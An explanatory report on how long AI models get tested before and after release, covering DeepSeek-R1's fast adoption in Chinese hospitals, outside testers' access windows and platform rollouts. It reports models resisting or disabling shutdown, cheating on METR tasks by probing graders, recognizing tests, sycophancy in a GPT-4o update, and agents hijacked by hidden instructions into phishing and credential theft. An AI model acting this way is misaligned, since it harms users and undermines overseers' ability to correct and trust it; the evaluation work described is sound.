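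- Databricks, a data platform, may redirect requests to a similar model when a developer gives less than 30 days' notice, provided that the replacement costs the same and is backwards compatible. Requests fail once the 30 days are over.

Retirement dates can also change. On 14 September 2026, Google Cloud postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from 2 October to 15 March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. This gave customers who had not yet migrated another 164 days, but the notice came 18 days before the original deadline, too late to help those who had already hurried their tests to meet it.

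### Platforms also make testing faster

A customer whose platform can add a model in minutes can start testing it almost immediately. Without a platform, engineers may need weeks to connect the model before anyone can test it on the organization's own documents. If an organization starts using a model four weeks after release and spends three of those weeks connecting it, one week is left for testing. A platform customer that starts using the model after only two weeks has nearly all of that time to test it, or about twice as long.

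Platforms have also built testing into the software. In AIP, users can give two models the same task and compare the answers side by side. They can also save test cases from their own work and rerun them whenever the model changes. Since November 2026, users have been able to see on a diagram of each workflow what share of these tests passed and which parts have no tests. For the refund agent, a useful test would check that it looked up the order before drafting the payment, which a public benchmark would not cover.

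Some organizations also roll out new models gradually. Under the software company GitLab's *Model Migration Process*, product teams adjust their prompts if needed, evaluate the new model and then release it behind a feature flag, a switch that controls who receives a change. They monitor its performance as they extend access. Microsoft advises customers to first list every application's model, version, upgrade setting and owner. Without this list, a company may not know which applications will change on a model's retirement date.

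These tools make a short evaluation window much more useful, though mainly for organizations that were already prepared. Writing good test cases takes time from staff who know the work, and a platform cannot supply that time. Palantir "highly" encourages customers to set up evaluations but leaves the decision to them.

Staying on a fixed version, often called pinning, delays the change only until the provider retires that version. Switching back to the old model restores the earlier behaviour for future requests, but it does not recall an email the new model has already sent or reverse a payment it has already made. When a model takes actions like these, testing it before the switch is much more useful than being able to switch back quickly.

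### What happens to the checks

Platforms shorten the security review more than any other check. An agency with an inherited approval can focus on its own site and use, and it loses little by not reassessing unchanged software. System tests also get shorter because the engineering that used to come before them is already done.

The check most likely to disappear is a person deciding whether a particular model is fit for a particular task. Nobody at the customer has to make that decision when Microsoft's router runs on its default settings, or when a retiring model is upgraded automatically. In AIP, a person still chooses the model for each workflow, but an administrator no longer has to approve every new model family. Customers who know about these defaults can restore the check by pinning versions and restricting the list of models.

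Platforms do not change the developer's pre-release evaluation or how long outsiders get to look for dangerous capabilities. They also do not make trials with real users much faster, because staff still need days or weeks of ordinary work to run into unusual cases, and a new model can change how they phrase questions and how much they trust the answers.

The old delays also had an unplanned benefit. An organization that began using a model six months after its release could learn from the faults other customers had already found, while one that switches in the first week has to find faults itself.

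## Early 2025: DeepSeek-R1 in clouds, hospitals and public offices within weeks

Organizations can also adopt a model quickly without a platform if its developer publishes the weights, because they can download the model and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, according to BigDATAwire. The table shows how many days later organizations adopted or evaluated the model. The last entry concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models.

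| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Adoption | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 9 | Microsoft offers R1 on Azure | |
| 30 January | 10 | Amazon offers R1 on Bedrock | |
| By 3 February | 14 | | The press reports tests by two security companies |
| 10 February | 21 | First recorded deployment at one of China's top 100 hospitals | |
| 25 February | 36 | More than 90 Chinese hospitals | |
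| 28 February | 39 | | Earliest clinical study that a later review found |
| Early March | 40 to 49 | At least 300 hospitals and 72 local governments, by separate counts | |
| 10 March | 49 | Amazon offers R1 as a fully managed service | |
| April | 71 to 100 | | Medical researchers publish a warning in JAMA |
| 30 September | 253 | | CAISI publishes its evaluation |

### What Microsoft and Amazon said about testing

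Microsoft had nine days after R1's release to test the model before offering it to customers, unless DeepSeek shared it early. The offer began on 29 January, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft brings DeepSeek to its cloud* (2025). In its own post, Microsoft claimed "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including security reviews and automated assessments of the model's behaviour, but gave no results. Customers could get access in less than a minute. A content filter was on by default, but they could opt out.

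Amazon emphasized safeguards that customers could set up themselves, and recommended its Guardrails filter for catching hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. At first, customers ran R1 on infrastructure they managed themselves or imported smaller versions of it. Amazon began offering the full model as a managed service on 10 March (AWS News Feed, 2025). By then, thousands of customers had deployed R1 models on Bedrock, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*. That figure presumably includes people who only tried the model briefly, so it is weak evidence of operational use.

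In June, Microsoft added an updated version, R1-0528, and suggested that customers run independent evaluations "in production", meaning after the model has gone live. Researchers had found that the new version, like the original R1, scored lower than other models on benchmarks for safety and for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A model can do badly in rigorous red teaming, so customers who read in January that Microsoft had tested R1 did not know how well it had done.

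### Chinese hospitals

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the most careful count of hospitals in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*. They searched the official websites and WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals. The first deployment they found was at the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University on 10 February. Within a month there were 37 deployments at 33 hospitals, and by late June there were 58 at 48 hospitals.

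Other counts are higher or start earlier. *DeepSeek reshaping healthcare in China's tertiary hospitals* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports that deployment began in January at major hospitals in Shanghai. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (Chen and Miao, 2025) describes deployment across nearly 90 hospitals of China's highest grade. The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025) reports that at least 300 hospitals had started using DeepSeek's models for diagnosis and decision support by early March, but does not explain how the hospitals were counted.

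Open weights help explain the speed, because they let a hospital run R1 inside its own building. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes rules that keep medical data local as a core barrier to models that run only in a supplier's cloud. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* lists local installations at several of China's highest-ranked hospitals, including the PLA General Hospital, where data must stay on site. At least 37 of the 58 deployments that Jiang and colleagues found were private.

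Hospitals wanted DeepSeek for more than paperwork. In the 58 deployments, the most common uses were:

- helping to diagnose patients (35)
- writing clinical records (29)
- coordinating appointments (28)
- recommending treatment or medication (23)

Jiang and colleagues excluded mere plans, but they dated each deployment from the hospital's first official announcement, and they warn that deployment does not mean full use. The 21 days to the first hospital therefore measure the time from release to announcement. Doctors there may have begun relying on the model weeks later, or a few may have tried it before the announcement. The review dates DeepSeek's release to 15 January, which would make the interval 26 days.

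Only 21 of the 58 hospital disclosures clearly mentioned an assessment before deployment, 13 gave a result, and none described the method or the test cases. Some hospitals may have tested without saying so, but Jiang and colleagues believe that most did no comprehensive assessment, largely because they had so little time. Five hospitals reported measures to manage the risks, and only one said that a physician had to remain ultimately accountable.

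The hospitals that did publish results reported diagnostic accuracy of 90% to 100%, while published studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with known answers found 62% to 88.9%. The hospitals may have chosen easier cases or tuned the system to their own work, but nobody can tell without knowing their methods.

The published studies were not strong evidence either. Half of them used 21 cases or fewer, and a model that is wrong in one case out of ten has an 11% chance of getting 21 in a row right. Only two of the 27 studies came out before April, and none examined a system that a hospital had installed. The review therefore found no system test, for any of the 58 deployments, published in enough detail for an outsider to check.

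### Provincial and city governments

A Chinese think tank claimed that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, repeats the claim to dispute it, but does not list what these governments used the model for.

Ding relies on reporting by Erica Zhao for the Chinese outlet Leiphone. Many government bodies and state-owned companies bought DeepSeek as an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. Sellers told Zhao that suppliers often advertised a deployment as soon as they had a deal, before adapting the machine to the customer's needs. Testing its reliability, fixing faults on site and teaching staff to use it could take months. According to Ding, some early buyers mainly wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek.

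Since April, enquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten, and only one leading vendor reported a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute. These are sellers' impressions of a single product, and a satisfied office may not need a second server. But a government could easily have appeared in the count of 72 after buying a machine and announcing the purchase, before any official used it. Zhao's sources described similar trouble in hospitals, where the machines might not support enough simultaneous users or might not work with outdated computer systems.

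### "Too fast, too soon?"

In April 2025, Zeng, Qin, Sheng and Wong asked in the medical journal JAMA whether Chinese hospitals had adopted DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". Wong Tien Yin, an ophthalmologist, is the founding head of Tsinghua Medicine in Beijing.

The Star reports that their main worry was that DeepSeek produces "plausible but factually incorrect outputs". Doctors who trust it too much could make a wrong diagnosis, and cautious doctors would have to check its answers when time is short. They also argued that running the model on site makes each hospital responsible for security, although many lack the means to protect their systems. Patients with complex illnesses and poor access to a doctor could also now get unsupervised medical advice from AI on their phones.

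Wong later told The Wire China that the process of training, evaluating, testing and monitoring medical AI "has not been clearly defined". China's 2023 rules on generative AI do little to define it, because they mostly apply to the companies that supply the technology. Jiang and colleagues want hospitals to have similar duties.

The closest thing to a reply is *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology*, a letter responding to other research by Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. They name privacy, cost and the difficulty of understanding a model's answers as the main obstacles to using language models in hospitals. They argue that DeepSeek eases all three because it is open, cheap and shows its reasoning. There is also a case for moving quickly. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* calls the shortage of medical resources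 a long-standing structural problem in China, and Chen and Miao credit DeepSeek with a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up.

The two sides' claims about patient records are compatible. Local installation keeps the records away from an outside supplier, as the neurosurgeons say, but it also makes the hospital responsible for protecting them, as the JAMA commentary says. Neither point helps a doctor judge whether a diagnosis is right. Nor does a 40-fold gain in follow-up, since a system can contact patients faster and still give some of them bad advice. The commentary's warning about errors is hard to dismiss when so few hospitals published any evidence of testing. But the warning is about what could go wrong, and Ding's account suggests that some hospitals were using the model less than their announcements implied.

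### What independent testers found

The first independent safety tests came out before the first recorded hospital deployment. The networking company Cisco tried 50 harmful requests from a standard set on R1, and the model blocked none of them. Some well-known American models were not much better. Meta's Llama 3.1, which also has open weights, failed 96% of the time. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* reports that in the same test, harmful requests succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

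Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, published preliminary results at about the same time. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* reports that R1 was 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output, and that it produced discriminatory output in 83% of bias tests, with severe results in areas including health. Enkrypt's chief executive thought R1 might still suit narrow applications if customers added safeguards and monitored it continuously.

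A hospital that read these reports would have learned little about whether R1 could diagnose pneumonia. Most of the tests measured how easily a malicious user could misuse the model, but a doctor asking for a diagnosis is not trying to misuse it. The bias results were more relevant. The earliest study on clinical cases in Jiang and colleagues' review came out on day 39, after dozens of hospitals had announced deployments.

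CAISI examined R1, R1-0528 and a later model, V3.1. It ran them from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, so the results do not reflect any filters that a cloud company had added. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models in the evaluation.

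CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on leading US models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login credentials. Agents running on the original R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. Hijacking matters most to hospitals that let the model take actions, such as sending emails. If DeepSeek only drafts notes for a doctor to read, a malicious instruction in a referral letter can corrupt the draft but can't make the model send an email.

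The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI called the results preliminary, according to MeriTalk. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because the US models included GPT-5, which came out about seven months later. But Cisco and Enkrypt had also found R1 weak in January and February, using different tests, and Microsoft had warned its customers in June. This makes the security findings credible, even if the exact ratios depend on the choice of US models. CAISI published its findings 232 days after the first recorded hospital deployment.

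### How open weights change the evaluation window

DeepSeek released R1 for download, so it could not recall the model later. OpenAI had kept GPT-3 on its own machines partly to avoid that problem. Microsoft could remove R1 from its catalogue, but a hospital with its own copy could keep using it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. It was still circulating widely long after it was withdrawn.

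A developer also can't rely on the safeguards in an open model, because someone who hosts the model can get around them, however well they resist hostile prompts. CAISI makes this point in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, even though GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

Open weights let testers examine a model without the developer's permission, so CAISI could examine R1 without DeepSeek's help. Li Xiaojian, chief executive of the Chinese testing company Fangcun AI, makes the same argument in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Testers can also run the exact version that users have and repeat a test years later. With a closed model, they may get only an early checkpoint.

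That advantage is smaller when users change the model or don't say which version they use. DeepSeek released R1, which has 671 billion parameters (weights), along with much smaller "distilled" models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, trained to imitate it. A safety result for the large model may not hold for a small one. More than half of the deployments in Jiang and colleagues' review had no disclosed version, so an outsider would not know which model to test.

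No supplier can retire a downloaded model, so customers can take as long as they like after release to evaluate it. A hospital could have waited 253 days for CAISI's results and still installed the same R1, though it would have gone without any benefit the model offered in the meantime. DeepSeek did not force any hospital to start in February. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals hurried partly because publicity on social media made them afraid of seeming technologically backward.

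Dangerous capabilities are different because the developer can act on them only before releasing the weights. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cites one unnamed person as saying that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for "frontier risks", but DeepSeek had not published the findings. The system card for V3.2, released in December 2025, did not mention safety testing before release. According to Transformer, V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, though outsiders could confirm this only after the release.

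### DeepSeek V4 in 2026

CAISI was much faster with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek released the model in April 2026, and CAISI tested it that month and published its results on 1 May, at most 30 days after release. But CAISI measured capability and cost, and reported no tests of jailbreaking or hijacking, the areas where R1 had done so badly. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then roughly eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched US models about two months old. CAISI's results, which covered cybersecurity skills, give some indication of how dangerous the model could be, but little of how easily somebody could turn it against its users.

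A broader safety assessment took longer. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out on 26 November and covers an August version of the model. If "0813" stands for 13 August, the assessment came out 105 days after that date. DeepSeek paid an agreed fee for the work that did not depend on the results, and Concordia says DeepSeek did not review or change the findings.

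Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that the August version was substantially safer than the April one and had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers. In some tests it resisted being shut down. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) also reports that users can bypass the August version's safeguards. By then, the April version had been available for at least 210 days, and DeepSeek could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

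DeepSeek released a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, on 17 October 2026, and Fangcun AI finished testing it eight days later without DeepSeek's help, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

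These dates do not show that independent safety testing has become faster. The press reported the first results for R1 within 14 days, while Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro took months. Two things did change. CAISI published its capability results within weeks of V4 Pro's release, and DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment and allowed its publication.

It is unclear whether organizations adopted V4 faster than R1, because there is no count of hospitals or governments using V4 to compare with those from early 2025. Developers adopted V4.1 Flash quickly. In the week after its release, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and it processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) before Fangcun had finished testing it.

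## 2024 to mid-2026: how much time outside testers get before release

Anyone could test DeepSeek's models once the weights were public. Before a closed model is released, the developer decides which outsiders can test it, which version they get and for how long. Since late 2024, published testing times have mostly run from a few days to three weeks. They have not become steadily shorter, but they leave evaluators little time for tests they have not already built.

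### Published testing times

The time a tester has access to a model can be quite different from the time it spends working on it, and developers often publish only one of the two. miclchen's survey collects most of the published figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that METR had seven days with that model, and OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini gives the 15-day figure. The other testers in this section are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; Apollo Research; and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

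| Model and release date | Tester | First access, or first day of testing, to release | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access for 7 days, working time not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks |
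| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 15 days | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Less than 12 days |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 21 days | 8 days |
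| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three working weeks contain 15 working days, but OpenAI does not say that it counted only weekdays.

Developers also need time to act on what testers find, as they did with GPT-4. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release, while SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before its release.

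METR had a week to test an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. It ran what OpenAI called "quick experiments", using agent software tuned for a different model, o1. The results were consistent with the benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. This was a useful check on OpenAI's figures, but much less than an independent search for dangerous abilities.

Calendar days are also a poor measure of how much work testers do. OpenAI says more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5's reasoning model, or about 12 hours each on average. GPT-4's outside experts spent at most about 2,000 hours over several months. OpenAI therefore got far more outside work on GPT-5, even though at least one tester, METR, had the model for only four weeks before release.

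### Are the periods getting shorter?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

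The comparison with 2023 and early 2024 partly supports them. OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 about seven months before its release. According to miclchen, red teaming of GPT-4o began about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, and outside groups had a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". But the GPT-4 and GPT-4o figures cover whole testing programmes, and any one tester may have had the model only briefly.

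The time outside testers get before release has gone up and down since September 2024. The fairest comparison is between models from the same developer, tested by the same organisation. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access to GPT-5 than usual, and that this had let METR "do a more meaningful evaluation than with past models".

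UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models better supports the testers who complain. It had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5, starting on Thursday 13 November, which would include six weekdays. Ten weeks later it had three working days for Opus 4.6. But this is a single drop, and the US government's testers at CAISI had a one-week window for both models. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

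The published record is also incomplete, because developers often disclose that outsiders tested a model without saying how long they had. The people who spoke to Axios may therefore have had less time than any of the testers in the table. There is good evidence that outside testing is usually short, but only weak evidence that it keeps getting shorter.

Testers can feel more rushed even when they get the same number of days. METR had at least twice as long with o3 as with GPT-4.5, yet it wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. It expected more effort to produce higher scores. Models that can work on longer tasks take more effort to test, so testers can cover less in a week in 2026 than they could in 2024.

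Developers could give testers more time, but outsiders have little power to insist on it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing times and restricted access to this dependence.

### What happens during an evaluation

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of software tasks a model can complete. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

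| Step | What METR does | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Arranges secure access and works out unfamiliar behaviour in the model's API | Earlier access and help from the developer's engineers |
| Drawing out the model's ability | Tries the model on a small practice set, chooses software to run it as an agent and fixes failures that are not the model's fault | Experienced staff, some automation |
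| Repeated runs | Gives the model six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all | More computing power and higher usage limits |
| Grading | Looks for cheating and checks that the model had enough room to work | Automatic flagging of suspicious runs |
| Review and analysis | Has several people examine the flagged runs and correct the scores | More reviewers |

The 1,000 runs would take about a day if nothing went wrong, because they can happen at the same time, but METR has to restart some of them when the software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. Even if the runs took no time, people would still have to prepare the model and judge the results.

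The second step, which evaluators call elicitation, matters most when a model does badly. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the agent software doesn't show it an error message. After six days with o1-preview, METR found that the model did no better than existing public models, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Small changes to the agent software had raised its performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

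A short evaluation is much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a model breaks into a test network on the second day, the tester knows it has that ability and can stop. If it hasn't broken in by the sixth day, the model may be unable to, or the tester may have needed more time. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave a similar warning about their joint tests of o1, calling them a partial assessment at one point in time.

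Some of the delay is easy to remove. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. The developer could raise the cap without postponing the release. Evaluators can also automate more of their work. METR has published Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

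Other costs are harder to avoid. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said buying information about one such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Evaluators have to build tests like this before the model arrives. Before then, METR also has to pay professionals to attempt its tasks so that it knows how long they take.

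Some tests will not fit between the end of training and release on any realistic budget. For example, researchers can test whether a model helps novices with the steps of making a biological weapon by giving safe laboratory tasks to two groups, only one of which can use the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests that developers might run them periodically and apply the results to similar models.

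Two weeks can still be enough for a well-defined question. Before GPT-5's release, two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to attack ChatGPT through its connections to other services. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI changed some safeguards before release and planned further work on the other risks. Two weeks was enough here because the groups were attacking a finished product with known methods, and a single successful attack would prove a flaw.

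### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's system card explains that Apollo found no blatant misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take "a significant amount of time" (as quoted by miclchen). Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

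Good behaviour is weak evidence if the model behaves well because it recognizes the test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use even when its output did not mention this.

Another week with the same tests would have produced more transcripts with the same weakness. Apollo needed time to invent better tests, and it could learn what was wrong with the old ones only by trying them on the new model. Access to an earlier version of the model, weeks before the final one, might have given it that time. Apollo's refusal was more informative than a reassuring score would have been, because it lets readers of the system card see that this question stayed open.

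The evaluator METR (2026) had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol but still got no firm result. It received the final version, a second version called "railfree" and the model's raw reasoning, which is the text the model writes while working out an answer. METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating.

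| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

In one task, the model cheated by hiding attack code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it. It cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks.

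METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluation depended partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

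The length of METR's access to the model is not public. More time could have let METR repair tasks and build longer ones, but extra runs of the existing tasks would mostly have produced more cases of cheating to classify.

### The 20-business-day standards

Two documents from 2025, both quoted by miclchen, give at least 20 business days (four working weeks) as the time evaluations should take. Appendix 3.4 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls this "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard for evaluations, describes it as "often necessary" for the various stages of an evaluation when the system is substantially novel.

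Both sentences leave room for exceptions. The EU sentence covers "most" risks and methods, so a developer could argue that an automated benchmark needs less time. AEF-1 limits its figure to substantially novel systems and qualifies it with "often", so a developer could give testers less time with a minor update. But somebody has to decide whether a model is substantially novel, which may be hard before testing it.

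Among the models in the first table with a published starting date, only GPT-5 met the standard of 20 working days. METR first got access to it 28 days before release, a period with exactly 20 weekdays, although its evaluation took three weeks. SecureBio first got access to GPT-5.5 about 15 weekdays before release, and UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6.

The shorter evaluations did not necessarily break either standard, because they may have used quick methods or covered models that were not novel enough. The figure is also a rule of thumb, two to four times METR's usual minimum of one to two weeks. That seems reasonable for a new kind of model, but it would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from cheating.

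### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published an account of the failure on 2 May. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison trial had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk before. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

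Another month of the same automated tests would not have found the sycophancy, because none of them measured it. A longer comparison trial might even have strengthened the case for release, since people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI thought this preference had also affected the model's training. It had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

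A suitable test could have been quick. For example, a tester could describe the same poor business plan twice, once as a stranger's and once as the user's own, and compare the model's assessments. A few hundred such pairs would take only hours to run. Extra time would have helped mainly if the uneasy expert testers had used it to turn their impression into such a test.

A longer testing period would also have helped only if OpenAI had been willing to stop the launch. The company had a warning before release and overruled it. Afterwards it promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements look good. Unlike a longer testing period, that promise changes who can stop a launch.

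### The developers' reply

Developers answer that the days before release are only the end of their testing. OpenAI ran automated evaluations on several intermediate versions of o3 and o4-mini throughout training, then repeated them on the versions it was about to launch. It described a similar process for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company also collected feedback on real tasks from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. A developer that has been testing a model for months needs fewer new tests in the last week than an outsider who has just received it.

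They also compare each model with one they already know. The Frontier Model Forum explains that if a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model that was safe enough to release, the new one should be safe enough too. A model of about equal ability can pass if it has the same safeguards as the old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues similarly that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. OpenAI used GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main comparison for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

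Reusing earlier testing work is a sensible way to save time when a new model is only slightly better than the last. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI replaced new human red teaming with sets of attacks from earlier models' red teaming. On one set, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers 51% of the time and GPT-4o 50%, so the two models were about equally vulnerable to those attacks. But reused attacks can only show whether known weaknesses remain, so they might have missed a weakness specific to GPT-4.5.

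Comparisons with earlier models also work badly when a model improves faster than expected or changes in a way that nobody is measuring. METR found that o3 exceeded projections from earlier progress and tried to cheat in about 1% of attempts. The GPT-4o update was a small revision of a familiar model, which a comparison would suggest needs little testing, but it had to be withdrawn. A gap in one assessment can also carry over to the next. A developer that compares a new model's alignment with that of Opus 4.6 has no formal Apollo assessment of that model to draw on.

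Developers and outside testers agree more than their dispute over the number of testing days suggests. The system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 both relay METR's view that testing a model only after training limits the assurances outsiders can give, and that testing during development may be important. They disagree about who does that testing. OpenAI ran its own checks throughout training, while outsiders usually start near the end.

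In February and March 2026, METR tried a different arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small unauthorized operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks and disabled or fooled the systems that monitor the company's agents, which nobody could do in three working days through a shared connection.

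METR considers regular assessments of a company much more promising for finding misalignment than tests of one model at its release. Regular assessments don't depend on a launch date, so a developer has less reason to hurry them, but they leave gaps between rounds. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* puts the second round in August to October 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 by then, so those models still needed testing in the weeks before their release.

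## August 2025 to late 2026: how many days platforms and their customers take

Once a closed model is released, customers can test it too. How long they have depends on when their platform offers the model and when they start using it in operations. Palantir dates its announcements of new models in AIP, so its delay in offering them is fairly easy to measure. That delay was two weeks or more in the summer of 2025 and about a week for most models in 2026. Few customers publish the date they start using a model, so their delays are much harder to measure.

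### From public release to AIP

| Model | Public release | AIP announcement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 21 August 2025 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 21 August 2025 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 12 February 2026 | 7 |
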